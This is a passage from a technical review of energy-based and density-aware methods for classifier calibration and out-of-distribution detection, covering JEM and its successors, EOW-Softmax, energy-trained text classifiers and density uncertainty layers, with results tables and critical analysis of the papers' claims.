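| Constant image | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Uniform noise | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first four rows are in the main text and the last two in an appendix. Over the first four, JEM's confidence averages 0.83 and the standard network's 0.79, but JEM leads only because of its score on the faces. Over all six, the standard network averages 0.86 and JEM 0.76. JEM's density scores lower than its confidence on every set except the noise. Its density score of 0.67 on house numbers still looked like progress at the time, because Glow, a well-known density model, scored 0.05 on the same test. Glow almost always gave house numbers a higher density than the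 photographs it was trained on.

JEM's density also varied with the content of familiar images. The 100 generated images with the highest density were all cars. Within a class, density was highest for centred objects on white backgrounds and lower for colourful backgrounds such as forest. By this measure, a frog among leaves is less familiar than a car on a white background, even though CIFAR-10 contains as many frogs as cars.

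The noise row shows the difference between density and confidence most clearly. JEM's density separated noise from photographs perfectly, but its confidence had an AUROC of 0.41, which means that in about 59% of pairs JEM gave the noise higher confidence than the photograph. Its average confidence on photographs was at least 0.88, because average confidence can differ from accuracy by no more than the ECE, which Yang and Ji report as 4.2% for JEM on CIFAR-10. Much of the noise must therefore have received high confidence too.

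The logits for such noise must follow the pattern of the earlier example with 2, −4 and −5, where the top logit is low and the others are far lower. The likelihood term rewards high energy away from the data, however the logits produce it. For uniform noise, the network produced high energy while its prediction stayed certain. On their own, JEM's class probabilities give less warning about noise than those of the standard network, whose confidence scored 0.97.

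Another experiment in the paper seems to support the opposite conclusion. Grathwohl and colleagues started from noise and changed the pixels until each network gave "car" a probability above 90%. The standard network's images still looked like unstructured noise at that point, while JEM's had developed visible parts of cars. This shows that JEM's "car" output responds to car-like structure, but the experiment covers only one class and a handful of pictures judged by eye. The AUROC on unmodified noise measures the problem more directly.

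The gradient-norm score is

s(x) = −‖∂ log p(x) / ∂x‖

that is, the negative of how steeply the log-density changes when the pixels change. Z does not depend on x, so the network can compute this exactly. The motivation is that, in a space with thousands of dimensions, the points of highest density can occupy so little volume that samples almost never land there. Grathwohl and colleagues expected density to change quickly around such points and slowly around typical images. For JEM, the score beat density on every set except noise, where the two tied.

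The reasoning behind this score fails in a simple case. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in many dimensions is densest at its centre, but nearly all its samples lie far from there. The slope of the log-density is zero at the centre and large where the samples are, so the centre would score as the most familiar point. The score's good results on images therefore need a different explanation.

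### Divergence and its cost

Grathwohl and colleagues had to intervene repeatedly while training the networks behind all these results, because training "regularly diverged", meaning that the loss suddenly grew out of control. They traced the failures to the buffer, which occasionally supplied an image with much higher energy than the rest, higher even than fresh noise. That image's gradient was orders of magnitude larger than the others, and a single update from it could ruin the network.

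Clipping large gradients, clipping energies and ignoring images with unusual energies either failed to stabilise training or made the results worse. Lowering the learning rate or sampling for longer helped, but slowed training. The usual remedy was to restart from a saved copy of the model with a different random seed. Late in training, when restarts worked less well, the researchers raised the number of sampling steps from 20 to 40.

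Each sampling step takes about as much computation as one ordinary training update, so with 20 steps per update, JEM takes roughly 20 times as much computation to train as the classifier alone. A run took about 36 hours on one graphics processor. Grathwohl and colleagues write in the abstract that the approach adds "little overhead", but later in the paper they call energy-based training at this scale "orders of magnitude slower" than training a classifier.

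### Faster and steadier training

Yang and Ji found that the official JEM code regularly diverged before epoch 60 of 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). When it did, the sampler was producing images with extreme pixel values. JEM++ therefore limits how far any pixel can move in one step. It also starts new chains from blurry class averages with matching random variation, instead of uniform noise. Their statistics are closer to those of photographs, which made batch normalisation usable again and allowed a much higher learning rate. JEM++ also reuses part of each gradient calculation for several small moves, so it needs fewer full passes through the network.

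| Model | Full passes per update | Accuracy | Minutes per epoch | Density AUROC: SVHN / CIFAR-100 / CelebA | Confidence AUROC: SVHN / CIFAR-100 / CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 20 | 92.9% | 30.1 | 0.67 / 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.89 / 0.87 / 0.79 |
| JEM++ | 5 | 91.1% | 12.5 | 0.89 / 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.88 / 0.86 / 0.78 |
| JEM++ | 10 | 93.5% | 20.1 | 0.63 / 0.64 / 0.59 | 0.91 / 0.88 / 0.82 |
| JEM++ | 20 | 94.1% | 32.5 | 0.85 / 0.68 / 0.89 | 0.94 / 0.88 / 0.90 |

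Accuracy and detection by confidence both rise with the number of passes. Detection by density goes up and down, though it should improve steadily if more careful sampling gave a better density and a better density gave better detection. The ten-pass version, which Yang and Ji recommend as the default, is worse at this than the original JEM on all three sets, although they write that JEM++ beats all other models by significant margins. With one result per setting, it is hard to say how much of the variation is chance.

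Yang and Ji report that JEM++ is better calibrated than JEM, with an ECE of 2.35% compared with 4.2% on CIFAR-10, and 3.3% compared with 4.87% on CIFAR-100. But JEM++ also changed the optimiser, the learning rate and the architecture, any of which can affect calibration, so the lower ECE is not evidence of a better density.

Another fix changes the loss. JEM gives every sample in a batch equal weight, so a single abnormal image can badly disrupt training.

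*Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) instead puts samples and training images into one batch and applies a softmax across it. A sample with very high energy then gets a tiny share of the softmax and barely changes the weights, which should reduce the kind of spike that Grathwohl and colleagues described.

### Versions based on adversarial training

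Adversarial training teaches a classifier to withstand attacks, which are small changes to an image chosen to cause a mistake. It resembles JEM in alternating between a search for troublesome images and an update that corrects the network's response to them. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, made the connection precise. Write E(x, y) for the negative logit of the correct class. Then

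cross-entropy = E(x, y) − E(x)

An attack that raises the cross-entropy tends to raise E(x, y), and training on the attacked image lowers E(x, y) again. Zhu and colleagues tracked both E(x, y) and E(x), the energy that is supposed to represent density, through 50 epochs on CIFAR-10. The updates consistently lowered E(x, y) on attacked images, but the changes in E(x) fluctuated around zero. Their own method adds log p(x) to the objective to give E(x) the consistent training signal that adversarial training alone did not provide. They evaluated it on resistance to attack and on image quality.

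In a 2026 paper, Jiang and colleagues measured how much an attack changes an image's energy. The average change was 10.18 for a standard network, 5.93 for JEM and 2.66 for SADA-JEM, a 2023 successor to JEM. The models' accuracies under the same attack were 0.06%, 7.28% and 43.64%, respectively. The paper's method, EB-JDAT, searches near each image for altered versions with high energy and trains the network to close the energy gap between them and the original. This reduced the average change to 0.89 and raised accuracy under attack to 66.12%.

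An attacked photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so it is reasonable for a classifier that recognises it to give it low energy. But energy can then no longer be used to detect the tampering, and closing the gap for altered cats does not raise the energy of trucks. The headline results of Jiang and colleagues cover accuracy, resistance to attack and image quality, but not calibration or OOD detection. The same is true of the results Knopov reports for DAT, another method from 2026, which replaces Langevin sampling with a bounded, noise-free search and generates much more realistic images than JEM.

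### A replication in 2026

Knopov trained the original JEM four times on CIFAR-10, with 40 sampling steps from the start. Two runs used the usual Langevin sampler. The other two alternated noisy and noise-free steps, adapting a sampler that works well in diffusion models (image generators that learn to remove noise in stages). The better Langevin run reached 92.88% accuracy, almost exactly the original figure.

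All four runs then collapsed, between epochs 115 and 132. In the runs with records of the final epoch, accuracy fell to between 12% and 24%. The largest gradient in an epoch, normally around 13, reached about 75,000 or more. The average energy of the samples rose from about −0.3 to nearly 38, while the training images' average changed by roughly 1. This fits the explanation that a bad image from the buffer sets off the collapse, though Knopov had not kept the batch-by-batch records needed to identify one. The scheduled learning rate reductions did not prevent the collapses, which happened after the rate had reached its lowest value.

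Knopov also measured how well energy separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers throughout training. These are the results for the two Langevin runs, which differed only in their random seed.

| Epoch | Run 1: accuracy | Run 1: AUROC | Run 2: accuracy | Run 2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89.8% | 0.486 | 89.1% | 0.348 |
| 45 | 89.9% | 0.424 | 90.9% | 0.338 |
| 65 | 92.2% | 0.558 | 92.6% | 0.544 |
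| 85 | 92.1% | 0.418 | 92.2% | 0.522 |
| 105 | 92.9% | 0.568 | 92.4% | 0.580 |

From epoch 65 on, accuracy barely changed, but the first run's AUROC fell below 0.5, the level of guessing, recovered, and fell below 0.5 again by epoch 115, shortly before the collapse. The best value in either run was 0.608, short of the 0.67 that Grathwohl and colleagues reported. So whether JEM "consistently assigns higher likelihoods" to familiar images, as they state, depends on the seed and on when training stops, and someone watching only the accuracy would not notice.

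At the best checkpoint, the average energy was −0.203 for CIFAR-10 and −0.081 for house numbers, a gap of only 0.12. Taken literally, this means the density is about 13% higher for a typical photograph than for a typical house number. Liu and colleagues' example from an ordinary classifier had a gap of about 4. The sampler's weak noise may be responsible for the small gap, because it makes the sampler behave as if the density were exp(−20,000 E), so tiny differences in energy are enough to guide it. A nearly constant energy adds little to the information in the class probabilities.

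On other unfamiliar images the energy score did better, with AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.79 on two sets of scenes and about 0.73 on textures, measured roughly ten epochs before each Langevin run collapsed. Changing the sampler made no detectable difference. Averaged over five sets of images, the AUROC was 0.702 for the Langevin runs and 0.708 for the others, and two runs with the same sampler could differ by more than that. Knopov estimates that a proper test of equivalence would take about 12 runs per method, or 680 hours on a high-end A100 graphics processor. The study measured OOD detection but not calibration.

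### The same comparison on tables

d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues (2026) tested the density term's effect on calibration more cleanly, using tabular data rather than images. In *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, they trained small networks on 29 datasets with numerical and categorical columns. They compared ordinary cross-entropy training with two versions of JEM built on the same network and trained for the same number of updates.

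JEM-SGLD uses Langevin sampling for the numbers and redraws each category in turn. JEM-ED avoids sampling chains altogether. It adds noise to a training row, makes several noisy copies from the result, and lowers the energy of the original relative to the copies:

average of log [w + average over copies of exp(E(original) − E(copy))]

The constant w keeps the estimate stable. The negative samples here are altered versions of real rows, so training doesn't need a buffer or gradients with respect to the input.

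| Datasets | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Average cross-entropy on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 small tables | Cross-entropy only | 0.822 | 0.146 | 1.523 |
| | JEM-SGLD | 0.832 | 0.077 | 0.493 |
| | JEM-ED | 0.829 | 0.121 | 0.858 |
| 5 larger tables | Cross-entropy only | 0.853 | 0.019 | 0.350 |
| | JEM-SGLD | 0.827 | 0.042 | 0.481 |
| | JEM-ED | 0.854 | 0.015 | 0.342 |

On the small tables, which have at most 2,000 rows, both density terms improved calibration, and Langevin sampling nearly halved the ECE. On the larger ones, Langevin sampling more than doubled it and JEM-ED changed little. This pattern would be expected if the density terms act as a general restraint on overfitting, which helps most when data are scarce. D'Hondt and colleagues draw the same conclusion. They report using almost none of the usual protections against overfitting, such as stopping early or penalising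 large weights, so the plain network was a weak baseline. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, was better calibrated than either JEM on the small tables, with an ECE of 0.056. The listed measures do not include OOD detection, so the experiment can't show whether the energies distinguished unfamiliar rows from familiar ones.

### How much density to mix in

JEM adds its two objectives. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the balance with a coefficient α, from 0 for pure classification to 1 for pure density fitting. At each step, they rescaled the density term so that its gradient was the same size as the classification term's before weighting. At α = 0.8, the density term's weighted gradient is therefore four times as large. They trained 11 networks with different values of α and compared them with human behaviour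 on six kinds of task.

The task closest to calibration used CIFAR-10H, a set of CIFAR-10 images that have each been labelled by many people. If some people see a cat in a blurry picture and others see a dog, a good model should split its probability between the two in similar proportions. The model's probabilities matched people's labels most closely at α = 0.8. Networks trained only to classify predicted the most common label but understated how much people disagreed, while networks trained only on density distinguished the categories poorly.

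People disagree about these pictures because they are ambiguous, so the test concerns aleatoric uncertainty about known classes, not the uncertainty that an unknown class should produce. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of modeling the density, because any change that softens an overconfident classifier can bring it closer to a spread of human answers. Temperature scaling at α = 0 would have been a useful comparison. Chang Ortega and colleagues also tested accuracy on altered images and whether the networks made the same mistakes as people, and both ends of the α range matched people less well than the middle. Their main results include neither ECE nor OOD detection. The best α ranged from 0.3 to 0.8 depending on the task.

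## Calibration experiments with an extra "unknown" class and with text classifiers

JEM represents density by the overall level of the logits, which does not affect the softmax probabilities, so it could give random noise high energy and still classify it confidently. Adding an "unknown" class for inputs that belong to none of the others lets that level affect the probabilities. A network for cats, dogs and rabbits then has a fourth output, and any probability it assigns to "unknown" reduces the total left for the three animals.

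Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) developed this idea in *Energy-Based Open-World Uncertainty Modeling for Confidence Calibration*. Their method, EOW-Softmax, generates its own examples of the unknown class, so it needs no auxiliary outliers.

### How EOW-Softmax trains the extra class

With K known classes, the network outputs K + 1 logits and applies the softmax to all of them. If u(x) is the probability of the extra class, the probabilities of the K known classes sum to 1 − u(x), so the confidence in any known class cannot exceed 1 − u(x).

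If the earlier photograph, with animal logits of 8, 2 and 1, has a logit of 6 for the unknown class, the probability of "cat" is 0.88 and that of "unknown" is 0.12. Subtracting 6 from the three animal logits changes these probabilities to 0.02 and 0.98, whereas the same subtraction in an ordinary softmax left the confidence at 0.997. Subtracting 6 from all four logits would still change nothing, so the effect depends on the level of the animal logits relative to the unknown one.

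The energy is the log-probability of the extra class, E(x) = log u(x), which is low when the network considers an input familiar. The loss has two parts:

average of −log p(y | x) over labelled inputs + λ × average of −log u over negative samples

The first part of the loss is the usual cross-entropy, with the extra class included in the softmax. The second part trains the network to label the negative samples "unknown". Langevin sampling produces those samples by stepping towards lower energy, which here means a lower probability of "unknown". The sampler therefore moves towards points that the network assigns to the known classes, and training then teaches the network to label them "unknown".

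Unlike JEM, EOW-Softmax samples features rather than images. Each sampling step needs gradients only through the last part of the network, so it takes far less computation than a pass through the whole network.

### Whether the class probabilities follow the density

Wang and colleagues prove that optimising this loss makes the extra output capture the distribution of the training inputs, with the K class probabilities summing to a value proportional to p(x).

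The loss is related to density through the likelihood gradient that JEM also uses. With E(x) = log u(x), the model's density is 1/(Z u(x)). Maximum likelihood training lowers log u on training inputs and raises it on samples from the model. The second part of the loss raises log u on these samples. On training inputs, the loss uses the cross-entropy instead of log u. The cross-entropy is an upper bound on log u because log u is never positive and cross-entropy is never negative.

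This upper bound is loose, so minimising it does not necessarily minimise the quantity it bounds. Suppose a classifier assigns a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.99 for "cat". It could assign the remaining 0.01 to "unknown", or it could assign almost all of it to "dog" and leave "unknown" with a probability of one billionth. The cross-entropy is 0.01 in both cases, but the implied density is ten million times as high in the second case.

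Solving for the minimum of the loss directly gives a more exact answer. If the negative samples have density q(x) and the network is flexible enough to reach the minimum, then

u(x) = λq(x) / (p(x) + λq(x))

So the extra class's probability depends on the ratio of p to q, not on p alone. Now suppose that the sampler also works perfectly, so that q(x) equals the model's own density, 1/(Z u(x)). Substituting this gives

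1 − u(x) = (Z/λ) × p(x) × u(x)²

The left side is the sum of the K class probabilities. It is roughly proportional to p(x) where u(x) is close to 1, that is, for inputs that the network assigns mostly to the unknown class. Elsewhere the factor u(x)² breaks the proportionality. For example, raising the sum from 0.5 to 0.9 takes a 45-fold increase in density, whereas proportionality would require a 1.8-fold increase. The sum still always rises with p(x), so under ideal conditions more probable inputs lose less of their probability to the unknown class, as they should in a density-aware classifier.

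Those conditions do not hold in feature space. The theorem applies to inputs, but the sampler draws features, which omit any information the network has not learned to represent. If an image of an airplane has the same features as an image of a cat, it gets the same u, no matter how improbable the airplane image is. Training also changes the features, so their density can change even though the images stay the same.

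The implied density also has an unsuitable shape when the last part of the network is a single linear layer. In that case −log u is a convex function of the features, so the density cannot peak around the training features and fall away on all sides. The value of 1/u is also at least 1 everywhere, so Z is infinite if the features are unbounded. A sampler that takes a limited number of steps will still produce usable negative samples, but they are not draws from a fitted density.

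The ReLU theorem of Hein and colleagues also applies to a network with the extra unknown class. One of the K + 1 classes gets nearly all the probability far enough along almost any ray from the origin, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will be the unknown class.

### Results on images and sound

Wang and colleagues report that EOW-Softmax improved calibration more than the best existing methods did. However, a lower ECE on familiar images would not show that the improvement came from density, because any probability the extra class takes from the known classes lowers confidence. For example, if a network is overconfident by 10 percentage points on average, an extra class that took roughly the right amount from every image would remove most of the error, even if it could not tell a typical photograph from an odd one. Shuffling the values of u among the test images, rescaling the class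 probabilities to match, and measuring the ECE again would help test this. If the ECE barely changed, the improvement would not have come from information about individual images.

The weight λ affects how much probability familiar images lose. At the minimum described above, an input that is equally probable under the training data and the negative samples gets u = λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.09 for λ = 0.1 and 0.5 for λ = 1. Choosing λ by its effect on calibration would therefore be similar to choosing a temperature.

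The extra class can also be used to detect OOD inputs, by rejecting any input for which u exceeds a threshold. This can work only if unfamiliar inputs have features like those of the negative samples. *Dual Energy-Based Model with Open-World Uncertainty Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* adapts the idea for OOD detection, using a dual classifier with one part of its output for the known classes.

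In *Robust Audio Deepfake Detection using Ensemble Confidence Calibration*, Kwok, Truong and Yip used EOW-Softmax to train networks to distinguish genuine speech from synthesised speech, with "unknown" as a third class. They averaged the scores of five networks and tested them on recordings with types of audio compression absent from the training data. The equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector misses fakes and wrongly flags genuine speech at the same rate, fell from 2.66% with ordinary networks to 2.03% with EOW-Softmax.

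Kwok and colleagues attribute this to better-calibrated scores, which should combine better. Their control suggests that most of it came instead from better individual networks. Picking one of the five networks at random gave an error rate of 3.52% for the ordinary networks and 2.90% for the EOW-Softmax ones. Averaging then cut the error by 24.4% and 30.0% respectively. If averaging had cut both by 24.4%, the EOW-Softmax ensemble would have reached about 2.19%, so better individual networks account for about three-quarters of the improvement. They also averaged raw logits, whose level the softmax does not fix, so calibrated probabilities would not guarantee comparable scores.

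*Ensemble Confidence Calibration for Sound Event Detection in Open-environment* (2025) found a similar pattern in a task with nine target sounds and sixteen kinds of background sound. EOW-Softmax improved detection, and combining it with an ensemble improved detection further. Neither audio paper measured ECE, so their results are evidence about accuracy on unfamiliar recordings but not about calibration.

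### Training text classifiers against rewritten sentences

In November 2026, d'Hondt and colleagues wrote that researchers had developed and evaluated JEMs almost exclusively on images. JEM is hard to apply to text because Langevin sampling changes an input in small steps, and words are discrete. *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) replaces the sampler with noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a network to distinguish real data from the output of a known generator.

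They started from RoBERTa, a language network already trained on a large amount of text, and trained it further on each classification task. The generator was GPT-2, an early model for writing text. At first it wrote whole sentences, but the classifier distinguished these from real ones too easily to learn much. So they hid about 40% of the words in a training sentence and had GPT-2 write a complete version. In a film review, for example, "absolutely and completely ridiculous" became "absolutely and completely hilarious".

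With eight generated sentences for each real one, the losses are

- for a real sentence, log(1 + 8 exp(E(x)))
- for a generated sentence, log(1 + exp(−E(x))/8)

Training adds two losses to the cross-entropy. The first falls as a real sentence's energy falls, and the second falls as a generated sentence's energy rises. Both have little effect once the network separates real sentences from generated ones. At an energy of −7.57, a real sentence adds only 0.004 to the loss. This avoids the problem of an energy term that always rewards larger logits.

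He and colleagues tried three definitions of the energy:

- a separate output, computed from the same features as the logits but not used for classification
- the usual −log Σₖ exp fₖ(x)
- the negative of the largest logit, which approximates the previous definition

In all three, the energy measures something other than the probability of a sentence. The fitted density is the generator's probability for the sentence multiplied by exp(−E(x)). At the optimum, therefore,

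exp(−E(x)) = probability under the data / probability under the generator

Energy is lower for sentences that people write more often than GPT-2 does, so a rare sentence can have low energy and a common one can have high energy.

### Calibration on eight language tasks

GLUE is a collection of English-language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. He et al. used eight of these tasks, with nine test sets. They calculated ECE over the probabilities of all the classes, not only the top one, so their figures can't be compared directly with those for images.

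They mainly compare against temperature scaling and scaling-binning, a more flexible correction. Both normally need held-out labels. A third method, PosCal, instead adds a calibration penalty during training. The last column below leaves out RTE and WNLI, the two smallest test sets.

| Method | Held-out labels needed | Average score | Average ECE, all nine sets | Average ECE, seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
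| Ordinary training | No | 0.802 | 0.102 | 0.082 |
| PosCal | No | 0.810 | 0.092 | 0.080 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted to training data | No | 0.802 | 0.096 | 0.075 |
| Energy from a separate output | No | 0.801 | 0.073 | 0.059 |
| Energy from all logits | No | 0.807 | 0.063 | 0.055 |
| Energy from the largest logit | No | 0.815 | 0.069 | 0.052 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted to held-out data | Yes | 0.802 | 0.072 | 0.052 |
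| Scaling-binning, fitted to held-out data | Yes | 0.802 | 0.052 | 0.033 |

All three energy terms improved calibration without noticeably lowering the average score. They were clearly the best of the methods that need no held-out labels.

The averages need some care because they include very small test sets. He and colleagues had to split each task's labelled development set into held-out and test halves, which left about 35 test examples for WNLI and about 140 for RTE. Yet RTE accounts for over a third of the total improvement from the energy defined on all logits, with its ECE falling from 0.279 to 0.148. On QQP, which has about 364,000 training pairs, the ECE hardly changed (0.034 to 0.033). A shortage of training data doesn't fully explain the gains, however, since MNLI is even larger than QQP and its ECE on the main test set halved, from 0.067 to 0.032.

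On the seven larger sets, temperature scaling with held-out labels did as well as the best energy term, even though it applies the same temperature to every sentence in a task. The practical advantage of energy training here is that it doesn't use up labelled examples, which matters most when there are few of them.

### One film review, before and after

He and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network taking p(x) into account, so that it "can be more conservative" on inputs it detects as out-of-distribution. They illustrate this with two negative sentences from SST-2, the film-review task. In one, the reviewer felt tired and drained when the film ended. In the other, the reviewer jokes that nobody needs a magic watch to stop time, because the DVD player will do it.

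| Review | Energy | Ordinary training: negative, positive | Energy training: negative, positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired and drained | −9.37 | 0.999, 0.001 | 0.998, 0.002 |
| Magic watch | −7.57 | 0.006, 0.994 | 0.345, 0.655 |

The ordinary network classified the joke as praise with a confidence of 0.994. Energy training reduced that confidence to 0.655 but did not correct the answer. The predictive entropy rose from 0.04 to 0.64, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69. The prediction on the straightforward review stayed almost the same.

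It is less clear that the network treated the joke as unfamiliar. The joke's energy of −7.57 corresponds to an estimate that it is about 1,900 times as probable under the data as under the generator. Even with eight generated sentences for each real one, the estimated probability that the joke is real is 0.996.

This network used the negative of the largest logit as its energy, so both logits can be calculated from the table. They are 9.4 and 3.2 for the straightforward review and 7.6 and 6.9 for the joke. The average logit, which the class probabilities do not determine, is about 6.3 for the straightforward review and 7.3 for the joke, so by that measure the joke is more familiar. The joke has higher energy only because its logits are closer together, which means the network is less certain about it. In this example, the uncertainty is at least as good an explanation for the higher energy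 as the reverse.

An example from QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, fits the explanation better. For a pair about producing oxygen by electrocatalysis, the energy was 4.22, and the probability of the wrong answer fell from 0.748 to 0.527. The average logit was about −4.3, roughly ten lower than the 5.8 for an easy pair, and the network classified this genuine pair as almost certainly machine-written.

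### Whether density awareness explains the improvement

For the two energies defined on the logits, He and colleagues found that SST-2 test sentences with higher energy tended to get higher-entropy predictions. They suspect that the strong coupling between energy and logits causes this.

Some of that trend would appear without any density training. With two classes and a constant average logit, moving the logits closer together raises both the energy and the entropy, so a plot of one against the other will slope upwards. To show that density information makes predictions less certain, a test would need to relate entropy to the average logit, or to a measure of familiarity from a separate model.

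The QNLI results fit the explanation less well. He and colleagues report that the trend was absent there, even though ECE fell from 0.043 to 0.016, one of the largest relative improvements among the nine sets. Calibration can therefore improve without the classifier becoming more cautious on high-energy inputs.

The energy can also come from a separate output instead of the logits, in which case the extra loss can affect classification only through the features that the two outputs share. This version achieved about three-quarters of the best version's average improvement and matched its ECE of 0.016 on QNLI. Learning to recognise generated text may make the features harder to overfit. He and colleagues observed that the ordinary network's calibration got worse once its accuracy was high, and that training it for longer increased its ECE further.

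The generated sentences suggest a second mechanism by which energies defined on the logits could improve calibration. A real reviewer could have written "Absolutely and completely hilarious", and a good classifier should call it positive. Raising its energy mostly lowers the "positive" logit, which makes the network less certain about an ordinary phrase. Because the rewritten sentences keep most of their original words, this lower confidence is likely to carry over to real reviews, as it may with JEM's realistic negative images. That would improve the ECE of an overconfident network even if its energy measured density poorly.

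Results from later JEM variants give some support both to a link between better density and better calibration and to a general restraint on overfitting. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022) reports an ECE of 2.04% on CIFAR-10 for SADA-JEM, compared with 5.5% for a standard classifier. Using more sampling steps slightly worsened both its calibration and the quality of its images, which is some evidence for the link with density. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* found the largest gains in accuracy and calibration on difficult problems and those with little data, which again suggests a general restraint on overfitting.

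Methods with no density model also achieve large improvements in calibration. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) train the network's last layer more slowly than the rest, using ordinary cross-entropy and no held-out calibration data. The last layer is meant to act as a calibrator while the other layers adapt to it. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the ECE from 26.6% to 8.0% and raised accuracy from 65.0% to 70.5%.

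The comparison is not entirely fair to the alternatives. The other layers started with ten times the baseline's learning rate, but their rate then fell tenfold every ten epochs, so they would have changed very little after the first few dozen of the 300 epochs. This resembles early stopping, which can improve calibration by itself. Temperature scaling left an ECE of 18.9%, which is surprisingly high because there is always a temperature at which an overconfident network's average confidence equals its accuracy. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards a probability of about 0.9 for the correct class rather than 1, did better than the new method, with an ECE of 4.1%.

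The same experiment shows that calibration on familiar images can improve without the network getting better at recognising unfamiliar ones. When Kalampalikis and colleagues used confidence to detect OOD images, their method lowered AUROC from 0.719 to 0.685 on CIFAR-100 but raised it from 0.840 to 0.870 on CIFAR-10.

Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, come closer to isolating the effect of energy because they leave the trained network unchanged. They fit one bell curve to the energies of correctly classified images and another to those of misclassified images. They then give each new image its own temperature by lowering or raising the usual constant according to the heights of the two curves at that image's energy. For one CIFAR-100 network, this gave an average ECE of 5.9% over clean and corrupted images, compared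 with 11.2% for ordinary temperature scaling.

This suggests that energy can help decide which predictions deserve less confidence. However, Kim and Kwon fitted their method on 400 house-number photographs as well as familiar images, and counted every prediction on the house numbers as wrong. They fitted ordinary temperature scaling on familiar images alone. Fitting a single temperature to the same mixture would show how much of the gain comes from energy and how much from the extra data. At extreme energies, both curves are close to zero and the temperature returns to the usual constant, so the method does not further reduce confidence on the images whose energies are least like those of the fitting data.

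## Experiments that set the uncertainty from an explicit density

JEM and the text classifiers learn an energy, but how much their class probabilities change with it depends on training. Other methods put a density into the prediction formula, so improbable inputs get less certain predictions by design. *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation* (Park and Blei, 2024) takes this idea from linear regression, where the uncertainty depends on how the training inputs are spread out.

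### Uncertainty in linear regression

Suppose a model predicts a number y as w times a single input x, plus random noise with variance 1/β. A Bayesian version of the model keeps a range of plausible slopes w instead of one best value. It starts from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/α and narrows it as data arrive. After N training inputs, the slope's variance is 1/(β Σ xᵢ² + α). A prediction multiplies the slope by x, so

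variance of y = 1/β + x² / (β Σ xᵢ² + α)

The second part is an energy in disguise. Let v = (Σ xᵢ² + α/β)/N, which is roughly the average squared training input, and let E(x) = x²/(2v). Then

variance of y = 1/β + (2/(βN)) × E(x)

E(x) is the energy of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v, fitted to the training inputs. For example, if the training inputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2, with β = 1 and α = 2, their squares add up to 10, so v = 12/4 = 3, and the energy is multiplied by 0.5.

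| x | Energy | Variance due to the slope | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

The constant 1 is noise in y, which no amount of data removes. The other part is epistemic and shrinks as N grows. If each training input appeared 100 times, the slope's contribution at x = 6 would fall from 3 to 0.04.

In this example, the energy is lowest at 0 even though no training input is there, because every line in the model passes through the origin and the slope makes no difference at that point. It would still be lowest at 0 if all four training inputs were 10. The energy measures how large an input is compared with the training inputs, not how many of them are nearby. Adding an intercept would move the lowest point to the average training input, but a single bell curve still couldn't represent a gap between two clusters.

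The correspondence is looser for classification. Park and Blei show that a standard approximation for two classes leads to a similar formula, but with each training input weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. An input with p = 0.5 then counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.99. They left out these weights because the weights could distort the density estimate. Their classifier therefore uses the regression formula rather than one derived from Bayesian classification.

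### The density uncertainty criterion and layer

Park and Blei turn the regression result into a requirement for other models, the density uncertainty criterion. A model with some randomness in it satisfies the criterion if the variance of its output is proportional to the energy of the input:

Var[f(x)] ∝ E(x) for every x

E is an energy that is never negative and that comes from a density model fitted to the training data.

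It would be hard to impose this on a whole network, so they impose it on each linear layer. If the layer receives the signals h from the layer before, unit j outputs

wⱼ · h + εⱼ √E(h) + ηⱼ

Here εⱼ and ηⱼ are random draws with mean 0 and variances gⱼ and bⱼ. Scaling noise by a number scales its variance by that number squared, so the square root makes the variance of the output gⱼE(h) + bⱼ. Park and Blei treat the constant bⱼ as part of the energy. The energy is ½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h, the many-dimensional version of x²/(2v), where the matrix Σ describes how the layer's inputs vary together.

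Training optimizes two objectives at once. The first fits the labels with the noise switched on, which also sets how much noise each unit should have. The second fits each layer's Gaussian to the signals that reach that layer. To classify a new image, the network runs 25 times with fresh noise and averages the class probabilities.

The confidence falls because the probabilities are averaged over runs with different noise. Suppose one of two classes leads by 3 in logits, which gives it a probability of 0.95. If noise raises the lead by 4 in one run and lowers it by 4 in another, the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.27, which average 0.63. But the same noise would hardly affect a lead of 20. The criterion concerns the variance of a layer's outputs, so it doesn't determine how certain the final prediction is. For the whole network, Park and Blei prove only that the variance of each output is at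 least some constant times the expected total energy of the layers.

This design does change predictions far from the training data, where an ordinary ReLU network approaches full confidence. In a single density layer, √E(h) and the top logit's lead both grow in proportion to distance, so the noise grows as fast as the lead. Each run becomes nearly certain, but the predicted class varies between runs. If the noise in a two-class lead has a standard deviation equal to the lead itself, about 84% of the runs give the same class, and the average confidence levels off at 0.84, which is better than 1 but still far from even odds of 0.5.

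### What the layers achieved

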